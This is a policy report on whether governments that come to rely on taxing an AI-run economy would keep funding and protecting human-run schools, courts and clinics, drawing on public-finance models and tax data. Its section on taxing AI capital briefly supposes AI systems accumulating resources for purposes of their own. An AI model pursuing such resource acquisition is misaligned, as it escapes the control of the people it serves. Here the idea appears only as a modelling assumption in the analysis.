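# Government dependence on taxing AI and the protection of human-run sectors

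## What is the argument about AI taxes and protected human work?

Taxes on people's work are the largest source of revenue for most rich governments. If AI systems took over most production, governments would have to raise money elsewhere, most likely from the companies that own or use the AI. Several writers on AI policy worry that a government that no longer depends on taxing its people's work would have less reason to look after them. This worry applies in particular to a society that has chosen to keep some work and decisions in human hands, because that choice costs money every year and lasts only as long as the government is willing to uphold it.

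In such a society, automated factories, warehouses, banks and software firms might make most of what people buy, with AI systems doing most of the work and making most of the decisions. These firms would form the AI-run economy. The protected human sector would consist of schools, courts and clinics where people do work that AI could do more cheaply. The law would require a human teacher in every classroom and a human judge in every criminal court, and the state would pay doctors and nurses to run the clinics. "Protection" covers everything that keeps this sector going: subsidies, public payrolls, purchasing rules, and laws that forbid the cheaper alternative.

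### Terms from public finance and the study of oil states

A government's tax base is the incomes, purchases, profits and property it taxes. Its fiscal dependence on a source of revenue is how much its budget would suffer if that source shrank or left. A government may tax a company heavily but hardly depend on it, if other revenue would soon replace the company's taxes.

Economists call income a rent when it exceeds what would keep the resource in use anyway. If a barrel of oil costs ten dollars to produce and sells for seventy, most of the price is rent. A rentier state lives largely on rents, classically from oil sold to foreign buyers, and taxes its own citizens little. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in 1970, writing about Iran under the Shah. Political scientists have since argued over the political resource curse, the hypothesis that resource revenue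 makes governments less democratic or less accountable. Any comparison with AI has to consider whether the money comes from abroad. A country whose AI companies sell to the whole world would fit the classic definition fairly well, but one whose automated industry sells mainly to its own residents would be taxing domestic production, even if few people worked in it.

The fiscal contract is a theory of why rulers share power. Rulers need money, but citizens can hide income or refuse to pay, and collecting by force is expensive. So rulers give taxpayers a say in government, and taxpayers pay more willingly. Reviewing explanations for the rise of democracy in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) describes a wartime version in which governments raised taxes to pay for costly wars and citizens demanded the vote in return. The theory implies that a ruler with another source of money has less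 reason to bargain with citizens.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument about protected human work runs as follows.

1. The AI-run economy grows faster than the protected human sector, so a rising share of government revenue comes from it.
2. Governments favour the activities that fund them.
3. Protection costs the AI-run economy something, because its taxes pay for the subsidies and the restrictions shut it out of markets it could serve.
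4. Therefore, as revenue shifts, the government's commitment to protection weakens.

If the AI-run economy grows much faster than the human sector, it could supply most of the government's revenue within a few decades. Suppose the two sectors start out equal in size, and the AI-run economy grows by 10% a year while the human sector grows by 1%. After twenty years the AI-run economy would make up about 85% of the total. It would supply the same share of revenue if both sectors were taxed equally, and 73% if it were taxed at half the human sector's rate. Ten per cent is the low end of the growth that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, considers possible in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

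Today's budgets are far from that. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to 2023 figures cited by Brookings, a Washington research institute. But there are already proposals to shift the balance. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labour. Even if AI makes the economy bigger, budgets may still be tight. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation moves income towards capital, which is taxed more lightly, so tax receipts grow less than output.

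The claim that governments favour what funds them combines two mechanisms, investment and bargaining. A government that taxes wages gains from educating people, because better-educated people earn more and pay more tax, but that return disappears once their earnings no longer matter to the budget. Bargaining power comes from the ability to withhold money. If a handful of AI companies supply most of a government's revenue, they can threaten to build their next data centre in another country. So a government might neglect its citizens, defer to the companies, or both. The distinction matters for protecting human-run sectors. A government that gained nothing from human schools might go on funding them for decades out of habit or conviction if nobody with leverage objected, but an objection from AI companies would carry weight if the government deferred to them.

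How strongly companies in the AI-run economy would object to protection depends on how much it costs them, which the argument leaves open. If the human sector stays the same size while the rest of the economy grows, the same schools and courts take up a shrinking share of output, and companies have less and less to gain from closing them. If teachers' and nurses' pay has to keep up with a much richer society, the cost of protection rises too. Restrictions such as a ban on AI judges also cost companies a market, on top of the taxes they pay, and that market may become more valuable as the systems improve.

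A parliament could also weaken the protections without repealing any law. It could let the subsidy fall behind wages, or grant one exemption after another until the human judge just signs what an AI system has drafted.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the reasoning comes from two works from 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, people influence these systems explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and also because the systems cannot run without human participation. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI gradually replaces that participation. The paper applies this to public finance through the idea of a rentier state, arguing that a state that relies on taxes from AI profits rather than from its citizens'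 labour has little incentive to ensure they are represented.

The discussion of "shifted burdens" extends this point. If automation pushes down wages, the obvious response is for the government to tax the AI companies and pass the money on to citizens. This replaces the lost income, but it makes people depend on the state for a living they used to get from many different employers. The state, meanwhile, gets its money from the companies instead of its citizens, so it depends on citizens less. People must then rely entirely on politics, and no longer on the labour market, to protect their interests, just when politicians have lost one of their reasons to listen.

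A salary in the protected human sector is structured much like a cash benefit. A teacher works for it, but the money comes from taxes on AI companies and continues at the government's discretion. People who live on a stipend have no work to withhold, but a strike by teachers or judges stops the schools or the courts, at least while the law prevents AI systems from filling in. The government can remove that leverage by changing the law.

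The shifted-burden problem is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues because it applies to one of their own remedies. To keep human influence, they suggest measures that include taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors, which is nearly the two-part economy described above. They acknowledge that such measures give up some of the value AI could produce, tempt people to get round them, and are mostly stopgaps. This is the closest either 2025 work comes to claiming that protection costs the AI-run economy something. They do not ask what a government would want to do with the subsidy after relying on the tax for twenty years.

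*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, centres on the claim that AI able to replace human labour resembles oil more than it resembles the steam engine. Such AI takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who control it can earn large revenues without needing a productive population. According to the essays, powerful actors care about ordinary people because people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because they affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. Good schools, roads, courts and safety nets follow from the first reason at least as much as from the second. The essays argue that governments will stop making this investment if the return disappears.

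They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to staff the army and the bureaucracy. AI could remove both constraints. Von Knebel's review supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. Rulers also extended the vote because they needed mass armies and an educated workforce, and automation could weaken those needs along with the need for taxpayers. If so, the shift in revenue would coincide with several other changes, and it would be hard to tell how much of any later neglect was due to taxes.

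Drago and Laine also say the curse is taking hold when national budgets come to look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. This warning sign is doubtful, because Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse, thanks to a strong democracy and a capable civil service that were in place before the oil. Knowing where a government's money comes from is not enough to tell how it will behave. Drago and Laine concede in general terms that an incentive does not make an outcome certain, though they think incentives shape societies in the long run.

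Others have since taken up the idea, including people outside academic research. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. His remedies include progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. In *Position*, a paper written for a machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models and repeat the comparison with rentier states. They conclude from the comparison that legislatures should pass such taxes soon, before governments lose the incentive to do so. Yet on their own account the danger comes from governments that earn most of their revenue by taxing AI rather than workers, and a successful surcharge would move governments toward that dependence. Being unable to tax AI at all may well be worse, since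 a government in that position could not afford benefits or protected jobs.

### How far the sources support the last step

Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *The Intelligence Curse* analyses a protected human sector in detail. The claim that a government's commitment to such a sector would weaken is an inference from their discussions of representation and public investment, and it needs separate support.

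Drago and Laine come closest to the subject when they answer the objection that some jobs are safe because most parents will always want a human to look after their children. They reply that even if parents want human teachers, nobody in power will have an incentive to fund the schools. They also want a law that bars AI systems from owning assets, running companies or sitting on boards, which would reserve a role for people across the economy. But they think institutional remedies alone will not be stable, and they put more hope in technology that keeps people productive.

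The reply about teachers works against schools as an investment in future workers, but it is weaker against schools in a protected sector. By definition, AI could run those schools more cheaply, so a government that insists on human teachers is already giving up money, presumably for some other reason: parents vote, or citizens think children should learn from people, or legislators do not want to hand education over to machines. Since the government was not getting a financial return from this choice, a shift in revenue cannot take one away. The shift could, however, leave the people who hold those other motives with less bargaining power and strengthen the companies that would rather sell their own services to the schools. The inference therefore depends much more on the bargaining mechanism than on the investment mechanism, which the oil comparison illustrates most vividly.

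One reply is that a society would probably set up its protected sector early, while human wages still paid for the state and workers still had strong bargaining power. The financial motive might then have helped create the protection even though it could not sustain it later, and the fading of that motive would be a real loss.

### Three different losses

"Governments will stop caring about people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

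Citizens might lose the democratic power to choose and remove those who govern. They might lose material support, so that incomes, health care and schooling get worse. Or the human sector might lose its reserved role, as AI systems take over the teaching, judging and nursing that the law had kept for people. Kulveit and colleagues address the loss of democracy, saying that a state that depends on AI profits has little reason to ensure representation. *The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about the loss of material support. The reserved role has received the least attention, though it is what "protected human work" refers to.

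Any of these losses can occur without the other two. Drago and Laine themselves cite Oman under Sultan Qaboos, an autocracy that spent its oil money on rapidly expanding public services. A rich automated state could likewise pay every citizen a generous income, hold fair elections, and let AI systems run all its schools. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. The citizens of that automated state would be disempowered only in the relative sense, and many might not mind.

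Citizens might even vote to stop reserving jobs for people. If an AI clinic is cheaper and has a shorter waiting list, patients may ask for it, and a government that answers to them will agree without any pressure from the companies that pay its taxes. But teachers, judges and nurses who have left their posts can no longer strike or refuse an order, so if a later government decided to cut incomes or suspend elections, citizens would have fewer means of stopping it.

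## Would governments come to be funded mainly by an AI-run economy?

The argument begins with a forecast that taxes on the AI-run economy will eventually raise more than taxes on people. No rich country is close to that yet. The table shows where governments at all levels got their tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with complete figures in the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| Source of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States |
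|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Tax on company profits | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, supplied about half of revenue in the average OECD country and nearly two thirds in the United States. Personal income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and the earnings of business owners, so these figures somewhat overstate the share that comes directly from labour. But people also pay much of their consumption tax out of wages.

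Taxes on company profits raise far less, and AI companies earn only some of those profits. Across 60 jurisdictions, large multinationals in all industries paid an average of 44.5% of corporate tax in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). If the same proportion held in the average OECD country, they would supply about 5% of all tax revenue. But corporate tax's average share of revenue across 135 jurisdictions rose from 12.3% in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), which draws on OECD data.

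The US federal government has recently moved the other way. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 85% of its receipts between October 2025 and April 2026. Corporate tax made up 6%, and customs duties brought in almost as much. These shares are calculated from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

### When wages shrink

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how taxes should change if AI becomes able to do practically all paid work. They divide the transition into two stages. In the post-labour economy, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. In the later artificial general intelligence (AGI) economy, AI systems also absorb a growing share of the output. Korinek and Lockwood look for the policy that is best for human welfare and do not predict what governments will do.

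Taxes on labour raise less and less revenue in the post-labour economy, however high the government sets them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back their work when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, for illustration, the ceiling is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. American governments now collect 25.6% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. With the same *ε*, no labour tax could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%.

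A consumption tax can take over because it reaches spending from any source. A 25% sales tax takes 20 cents of every dollar a shopper spends, whether the dollar came from wages, dividends or savings. Korinek and Lockwood show that such a tax, if held constant, has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. It also doesn't reduce the reward for saving, whereas a yearly tax on investment returns discourages people from building up capital. They estimate that the United States could replace all its current taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. In practice, evasion and administrative costs would limit the rate, and in that case they see a supporting role for taxes on capital. They would also tax rents heavily, including monopoly profits, because a company would keep operating even if it kept less of them.

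Under this system, tax statistics could be misleading about who funds the state. Someone who lives on a $30,000 government benefit and spends all of it would pay $6,000 in tax at the 25% rate, but that money came from the government. The net revenue would come from people with other incomes, above all the owners of AI companies. So the government would depend on the AI-run economy even though ordinary shoppers appeared to be paying the tax. Companies' threats to leave would matter less, because a consumption tax applies where the customer lives, but the companies' owners could still move.

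### Harvesting the capital of AI systems

Consumption taxes stop working well if consumers don't buy most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this might happen if a few owners of AI companies already have everything they want and leave their profits in the business, or if AI systems accumulate resources for purposes of their own. In either case, the output goes into more computers, robots and power plants, which a consumption tax doesn't cover.

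They propose taxing the capital itself, which they compare to harvesting from a growing tree. In the model, a single AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own purposes, and the government cannot tax that part. The government takes a fixed fraction of the remainder for people to consume, and the entity reinvests the rest. A higher tax rate gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow, so the tax base is smaller in every later year.

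The best tax rate in the simplest version of the model is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption now. If they value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, the rate is 4%. More patient societies should therefore tax less and let the capital grow. The rate doesn't depend on the capital's productivity or the AI entity's goals. Faster growth gives people a reason to wait, because they can collect more later, but it also makes them richer in future, which gives them a reason to take more now. In this version, the two effects cancel exactly.

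A 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the entity's whole stock of resources, not just its annual profit. Suppose the entity starts the year with capital worth $100 billion and, after growth and its own spending, has $120 billion. The tax takes $4.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the gain, and leaves capital of $115.2 billion. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who care more about spreading consumption evenly over time. Since such people expect to be much richer later, they want more of the revenue early, and the best rate rises to about 11%. That would raise some $12.7 billion in the first year but leave only about $107 billion to grow. After roughly fourteen years, the 4% tax would raise more each year.

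In an economy like this, practically all government revenue would come from AI, just as the argument forecasts. But the model assumes that the government wants only to make people better off, and that the AI entity neither hides its capital nor moves it abroad. Existing corporate taxes are also a poor starting point for a harvesting tax, which would have to reach the ordinary return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood point out that companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which together come close to exempting that return.

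### Thirty years of American budgets

An economy without human labour is an extreme case. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines more moderate changes to the US federal budget over thirty years. It starts from CBO projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%, and adds four scenarios for AI's effects, none of them meant as a prediction. Productivity in the table means output from a given amount of labour and capital.

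| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on work | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, relative to CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 point | The richest fifth | About 49% of GDP lower |
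| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, labour force participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

Debt falls further when the richest fifth receive the gains because they pay a higher average federal tax rate, 25.9% against 20.6% for all households. This advantage disappears when all the gains go to capital. In that case, GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have been, twice the effect in the other scenarios, but debt improves no more than in the two scenarios where the richest fifth receive the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income.

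The reason is that the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of AI's extra income comes from new investments that just cover their cost, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, which they cut to 15% to allow for evasion. If labour and capital in the richest fifth shared the gains instead, debt after thirty years would be lower than projected by 94% of GDP. Light taxation of capital therefore adds debt equal to 45% of GDP by then.

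Their assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how far the source of federal revenue would shift. If GDP without AI is 100 and federal revenue is 17, about today's proportion, AI adds 35 of capital income, and a 15% tax on that raises a little over 5. About a quarter of federal revenue would then come from AI's contribution to growth, and the rest from income that would have existed anyway. Total revenue would slip from 17% of GDP to about 16.5%. This leaves out the wages that displaced workers lose to capital, so the true shift would be somewhat larger. Still, even in the scenario most favourable to capital, the federal budget would not depend mainly on AI by the 2050s. That would take growth closer to the 10% a year that Amodei considers possible, or a much bigger fall in wages.

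The improvement in debt is also less certain than the table suggests, because most of it comes from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, and Dynan and colleagues doubt that would happen.

### How far labour's share would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes new taxes on AI, considers the worry overstated. Its May 2026 paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far labour's share of US income would have to fall before tax revenue dropped below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. The share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in the first year. Growth would then make up the lost revenue, so the share would have to keep falling, to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. ITIF calls this close to implausible because the labour share has fallen by an average of only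 0.1% a year over 73 years.

The result depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4.5% a year, roughly the American average over the past two decades before adjusting for inflation. Teachers' pay and the price of medicines rise with inflation too, so the same number of dollars would buy a government much less after ten years. At 2% growth, close to the rate after inflation, the labour share would have to fall only to about 39% by the tenth year for revenue to drop below its starting level.

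ITIF also assumes a labour tax rate of 17%, so labour supplies only about 57% of federal revenue. The share is about three quarters in the figures Brookings cites. With that share and 2% growth, the tenth-year threshold rises again, to about 43%. A fall of 14 points in a decade would still be far outside American experience, but much less extreme than a fall of 36.

One of ITIF's simplifications makes revenue look more fragile than it is. The calculation subtracts the tax that workers no longer pay but doesn't add any tax on the profits that replace their wages. If the government taxed those profits at 15%, the rate in Dynan and colleagues' capital scenario, it would recover most of the loss.

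The claim that labour's share is stable has also weakened. According to ITIF, the share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The two sources may use different measures, so the gap between their figures may not reflect a sudden drop. The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg interviewed, attributes the productivity gains behind the decline mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment that came before the AI boom.

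For protected human work, the important question is how much the government depends on AI for revenue, which ITIF's calculation does not address. That dependence can grow even while total revenue rises. On ITIF's assumptions, labour supplies less than half of federal revenue once its share of income falls below 43%, and only a third when that share reaches 21%. If rising taxes on AI companies made up for the lost taxes on wages, the Treasury would have no shortfall, but AI companies would have replaced workers as its main source of revenue.

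### If the AI-run economy pays little tax

This argument assumes that governments manage to tax AI companies. If they do not, they will still depend on human taxpayers, however large the AI-run economy becomes.

Companies can legally avoid tax by continuing to invest. Suppose a company earns $100 billion before the cost of new equipment and spends all of it on chips. If the law spreads the deduction over five years, the company deducts $20 billion this year and pays the 21% US corporate tax on the remaining $80 billion, or $16.8 billion. If the law lets it deduct the whole cost immediately, it pays nothing. If it then stops investing, it will owe tax on its full profits the next year because it will have no deductions left from the chips. But a company that puts every year's profits into new equipment can keep postponing the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity, which reinvests whatever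 it does not spend on itself, would pay very little under a tax that allows immediate deductions.

The United States introduced more generous deductions of this kind in 2025, just as spending on data centres took off. In the fiscal year that ended that September, corporate tax receipts fell by $77 billion, or 15%, while individual income and payroll taxes rose by $260 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates 2025 Deficit Totaled $1.8 Trillion*. In September 2026, Faler (2026) reported in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that corporate payments were down a further 25%, or $96 billion, although profits were soaring. Individual income and payroll taxes rose by $169 billion over the first nine months of that fiscal year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

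Tax bills have also fallen at two of the largest technology companies. Faler reports that Microsoft told investors its current tax bill had fallen from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group, puts Microsoft's federal tax rate at 2.44% on about $101 billion of US profit. Amazon owed $2.8 billion in federal cash taxes for 2025, down from more than $7 billion, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*.

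AI investment does not explain the whole decline. Drugmakers, retailers and airlines have used tax breaks too. ITEP's *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025* found an average federal rate of 10.4% among 706 profitable corporations. Faler mentions other causes, including the end of instalments on a one-off tax on overseas profits and refunds of tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Companies give little explanation with their quarterly payments, so nobody can yet say how much of the fall is due to AI.

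The Treasury has also collected some tax from the AI boom. Engineers pay income tax on their salaries, and shareholders pay it when they sell at a profit. In the CBO figures for October 2025 to April 2026, taxes withheld from pay and similar income rose by 3%, while other individual payments, which include much of the tax on investment gains and business income, rose by 11% after refunds. Some of the growth in individual taxes may therefore have come from AI wealth.

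Companies can also avoid tax by moving profits abroad, without moving any data centres. A company can assign its software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report the income there. After reviewing the filings of nearly 500 companies, Drucker and Freedman (2026), in *Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print*, concluded that American companies had avoided at least $40 billion in income taxes since the start of 2025, helped by the Trump administration's withdrawal from an international effort against offshore avoidance. Tax deductions can draw profits back. Michel, in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, says that a deduction for export income is widely credited with bringing hundreds of billions of dollars of intellectual property back to the United States. But a government that has to offer such deductions to keep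 profits at home collects less tax on them.

Human taxpayers may then have to pay more. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) notes that labour income is already the main source of funding for social protection in most rich countries, and that ageing is shrinking the number of workers. Governments short of money often turn to workers first. The OECD (2025) found that personal income tax revenue grew relative to GDP in 28 of 36 countries in 2024, as governments raised effective rates on labour to cover spending. The EU's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) observes that member states have several politically feasible ways to raise labour taxes. The same report finds that corporate tax has helped shift European revenue towards capital over the past decade, so the American decline is not a general pattern.

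An untaxed AI-run economy would both help and hurt the protected human sector. The government would still need people who earn and pay tax, but protected jobs would not supply much of its revenue. A teacher on a public salary of $60,000 who pays $15,000 in tax still costs the government $45,000, which has to come from outside the public payroll. If the human sector shrank to 15% of the economy, taxing it at 34%, the average OECD tax burden, would raise only about 5% of total output. That might not pay for the same schools and courts if teachers' pay had to keep up with incomes in a much richer society.

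This situation might not last. In the United States, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to curb the tax breaks for investment in data centres, and Faler cites a July 2026 poll in which more Americans opposed data centres than supported them. Even without a new law, companies would start paying the tax once they slowed their investment and used up their deductions. A government that had relied on taxing workers during the building boom could then, within a few years, be getting a large part of its budget from AI companies.

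## How would the source of revenue change what a government gains from protection?

If AI companies come to supply most of a government's revenue, whether the government gains less from protecting human work depends on what it wants. Economists have often studied the least generous case, a ruler who wants only money. Skaperdas (2011) considers a ruler who maximises tax revenue minus the costs of governing, which is a useful simplification of many states that have existed. This case is a hard test for the protected human sector because such a ruler values teachers and judges only for the revenue they bring in.

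### A ruler's stake in what he taxes

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, while one who stays and keeps the others out collects more in the long run by taking only a part, because people who keep the rest have a reason to go on producing. The settled bandit also gains from paying for public order or roads if they raise the incomes he taxes. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest.

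Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the idea into a model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In the notation of Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, the ruler chooses a tax rate *T* and an amount of public spending *G* to maximise his surplus:

surplus = *T* × *Y* − *G*

Here *Y* is the country's output, which rises with public spending and falls as taxes discourage work and investment. The ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected no more. He raises spending until the last unit brings back exactly one unit of tax. If *Y<sub>G</sub>* is the output that one more unit of spending adds, he stops where

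*T* × *Y<sub>G</sub>* = 1, or *Y<sub>G</sub>* = 1/*T*.

A ruler who takes a third of all income therefore spends until the last unit spent adds three units to output. He would not build a road that cost one unit and added two, because he would get back only two thirds of a unit.

McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, points out that the model's ruler is a single actor with no internal disputes who spends nothing on staying in power, and that the model has no time dimension. Of these omissions, the cost of staying in power matters most for protected work.

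### A worked example

Suppose human output starts at 80 and grows by 1% a year, while AI output starts at 20 and grows by 10%. The government taxes both at 30%. To protect the human sector, it pays a subsidy worth a fifth of human output to top up the wages of teachers, nurses and judges. It also keeps AI systems out of courts and classrooms, which leaves AI output 2% lower than it would otherwise be.

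| Year | Human output | AI output | Human share of revenue | Subsidy as a share of AI output | Revenue from the human sector | Revenue lost to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 24 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 108 | 349 | 24% | 6% | 32 | 2 |
| 50 | 132 | 2,348 | 5% | 1% | 39 | 14 |
| 62 | 148 | 7,368 | 2% | 0.4% | 44 | 44 |

The dates depend almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates. Growth of 10% a year for 62 years would multiply AI output by nearly 370, and no economy has ever grown that much in that time. If AI output grew by 5% a year instead, people would still supply more than half of revenue after 30 years, and the restriction would cost less than the human sector pays in tax until about year 136.

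A government that could barely afford protection at the start could later pay for it easily. The subsidy initially costs 16, when total revenue is 30 and taxes on AI bring in only 6. Within twelve years, taxes on AI alone would cover it. The subsidy takes 16% of all revenue in year 30 and less than 4% in year 50.

This result assumes that the subsidy grows only as fast as human output, so most of the saving in the example comes from letting the human sector fall behind the rest of the economy. If nurses' pay had to keep up with incomes in the whole economy, the government might have to hold the subsidy at its original 16% of total output. The subsidy would still fall to about 21% of AI output in year 30, but it would stay at 53% of government revenue permanently.

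By contrast, the restriction costs the government almost nothing in the first year, but the cost grows with AI output and from about year 62 exceeds all the tax the human sector pays. As a share of total revenue, however, the loss rises from 0.4% and levels off at nearly 2%, because the restriction never costs more than 2% of AI output.

If a restriction slowed the growth of AI, the loss of AI output would keep growing. Cutting growth from 10% to 9.8% a year, for example, would leave output 5% lower after 30 years and 9% lower after 50. A ban on AI judges probably wouldn't slow growth, but a rule that required human approval of every business decision might.

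A government that responded only to these costs would be more likely to drop the restrictions than the subsidies. It could keep paying teachers and judges while letting AI systems take over more and more of their work.

### A smaller share does not mean a smaller return

It is tempting to conclude that a government has less reason to spend money on people once they supply only 5% of its revenue. McGuire and Olson's model doesn't support that conclusion. With two sectors, human output *H* and AI output *A*, the ruler's surplus becomes

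*T* × (*H* + *A*) − *G*,

and another unit spent on the human sector pays for itself if

*T* × *H<sub>G</sub>* ≥ 1.

*H<sub>G</sub>* is the human output added by the extra unit of spending. At a tax rate of 30%, it has to be at least 3.3 for the added tax to cover the spending. This condition does not depend on the human sector's share of revenue. A training programme that costs 1 and raises human output by 4 returns 1.2 in tax whether people supply 80% of revenue or 5%, so a ruler who had become rich from another source would still be foolish to turn it down.

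Several other changes could reduce the return, and some of them may well happen at the same time as the fall in share.

A government with plenty of AI revenue might cut taxes on people. Voters would welcome the cut, but it would reduce or remove the government's financial stake in their earnings. Rentier states have a weak stake of this kind from the beginning. At a tax rate of 10%, spending on the human sector has to add 10 units of output for every unit spent to pay for itself, and at a rate of zero it can never do so.

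Human skills might also lose value. If AI systems do an engineer's work for less, training another engineer adds little to output. Drago and Laine mean this when they say that powerful actors will stop investing in people. It could happen while human workers still supply most government revenue.

A government might also raise more revenue by spending the money elsewhere. Suppose a unit spent on the electricity grid adds 5 units to AI output and returns 1.5 units in tax. A government that can borrow cheaply will pay for both the grid and the training programme, but one that can't borrow will pay for the grid first, and the training may wait for years.

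An official who decides how much to spend on schools may leave office before most of the resulting tax revenue arrives. *Tax Structure and Government Behavior* (Gordon and Wilson, 1999) models officials who benefit from the revenue that comes in while they hold office. Suppose a unit of spending on schools raises human output by a quarter of a unit a year for 20 years, and the government taxes that output at 30%. The government gets back 1.5 units in tax, but less than 0.4 units arrive before an official who leaves after five years is gone. Short terms of office therefore discourage spending on education at any level of AI output.

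#### Protection as a bad investment

All of this concerns spending that makes people more productive, but protection mostly keeps people in jobs they would otherwise lose to AI. If one unit of subsidy preserves one unit of human output, the ruler gets back 0.30 in tax and loses the other 0.70, in year 0 and year 50 alike.

A ruler who wanted only revenue would therefore have no reason to provide the subsidy, whatever the human share. The shift in revenue can erode the subsidy only by weakening some other motive for protecting human work.

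Restrictions can pay, at least under some tax systems. If a restriction moves work from AI systems to people, it raises revenue when

*T<sub>H</sub>* × (gain in human output) > *T<sub>A</sub>* × (loss in AI output),

where *T<sub>H</sub>* and *T<sub>A</sub>* are the tax rates on the two sectors. With equal rates, people would have to gain more output than AI lost, which is unlikely if AI is the cheaper producer. But suppose the government taxes human output at 30% and AI at 15%, the rate Dynan and colleagues assume for AI's capital income. Then the restriction raises revenue whenever the human sector gains more than half of what the AI-run economy loses.

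In Gordon and Wilson's model, officials favour whatever their government taxes most heavily. They got the idea from China, where private and other nonstate firms grew rapidly despite tax rates high enough to discourage almost any investment. Most of the tax went to local governments, so local officials had a strong interest in helping the firms expand. By the same reasoning, a high tax on cigarettes gives officials a reason to do less to discourage smoking.

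By this reasoning, a higher tax on AI companies would give officials a larger stake in AI's growth. A government that taxed AI lightly would have less money for the human sector but more reason to keep work there. The argument depends on Gordon and Wilson's starting assumption that a department's budget rises roughly in line with total tax revenue and that its officials benefit. A judge or school inspector on a fixed salary may not care at all whether revenue grows.

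### What taxpayers can withhold

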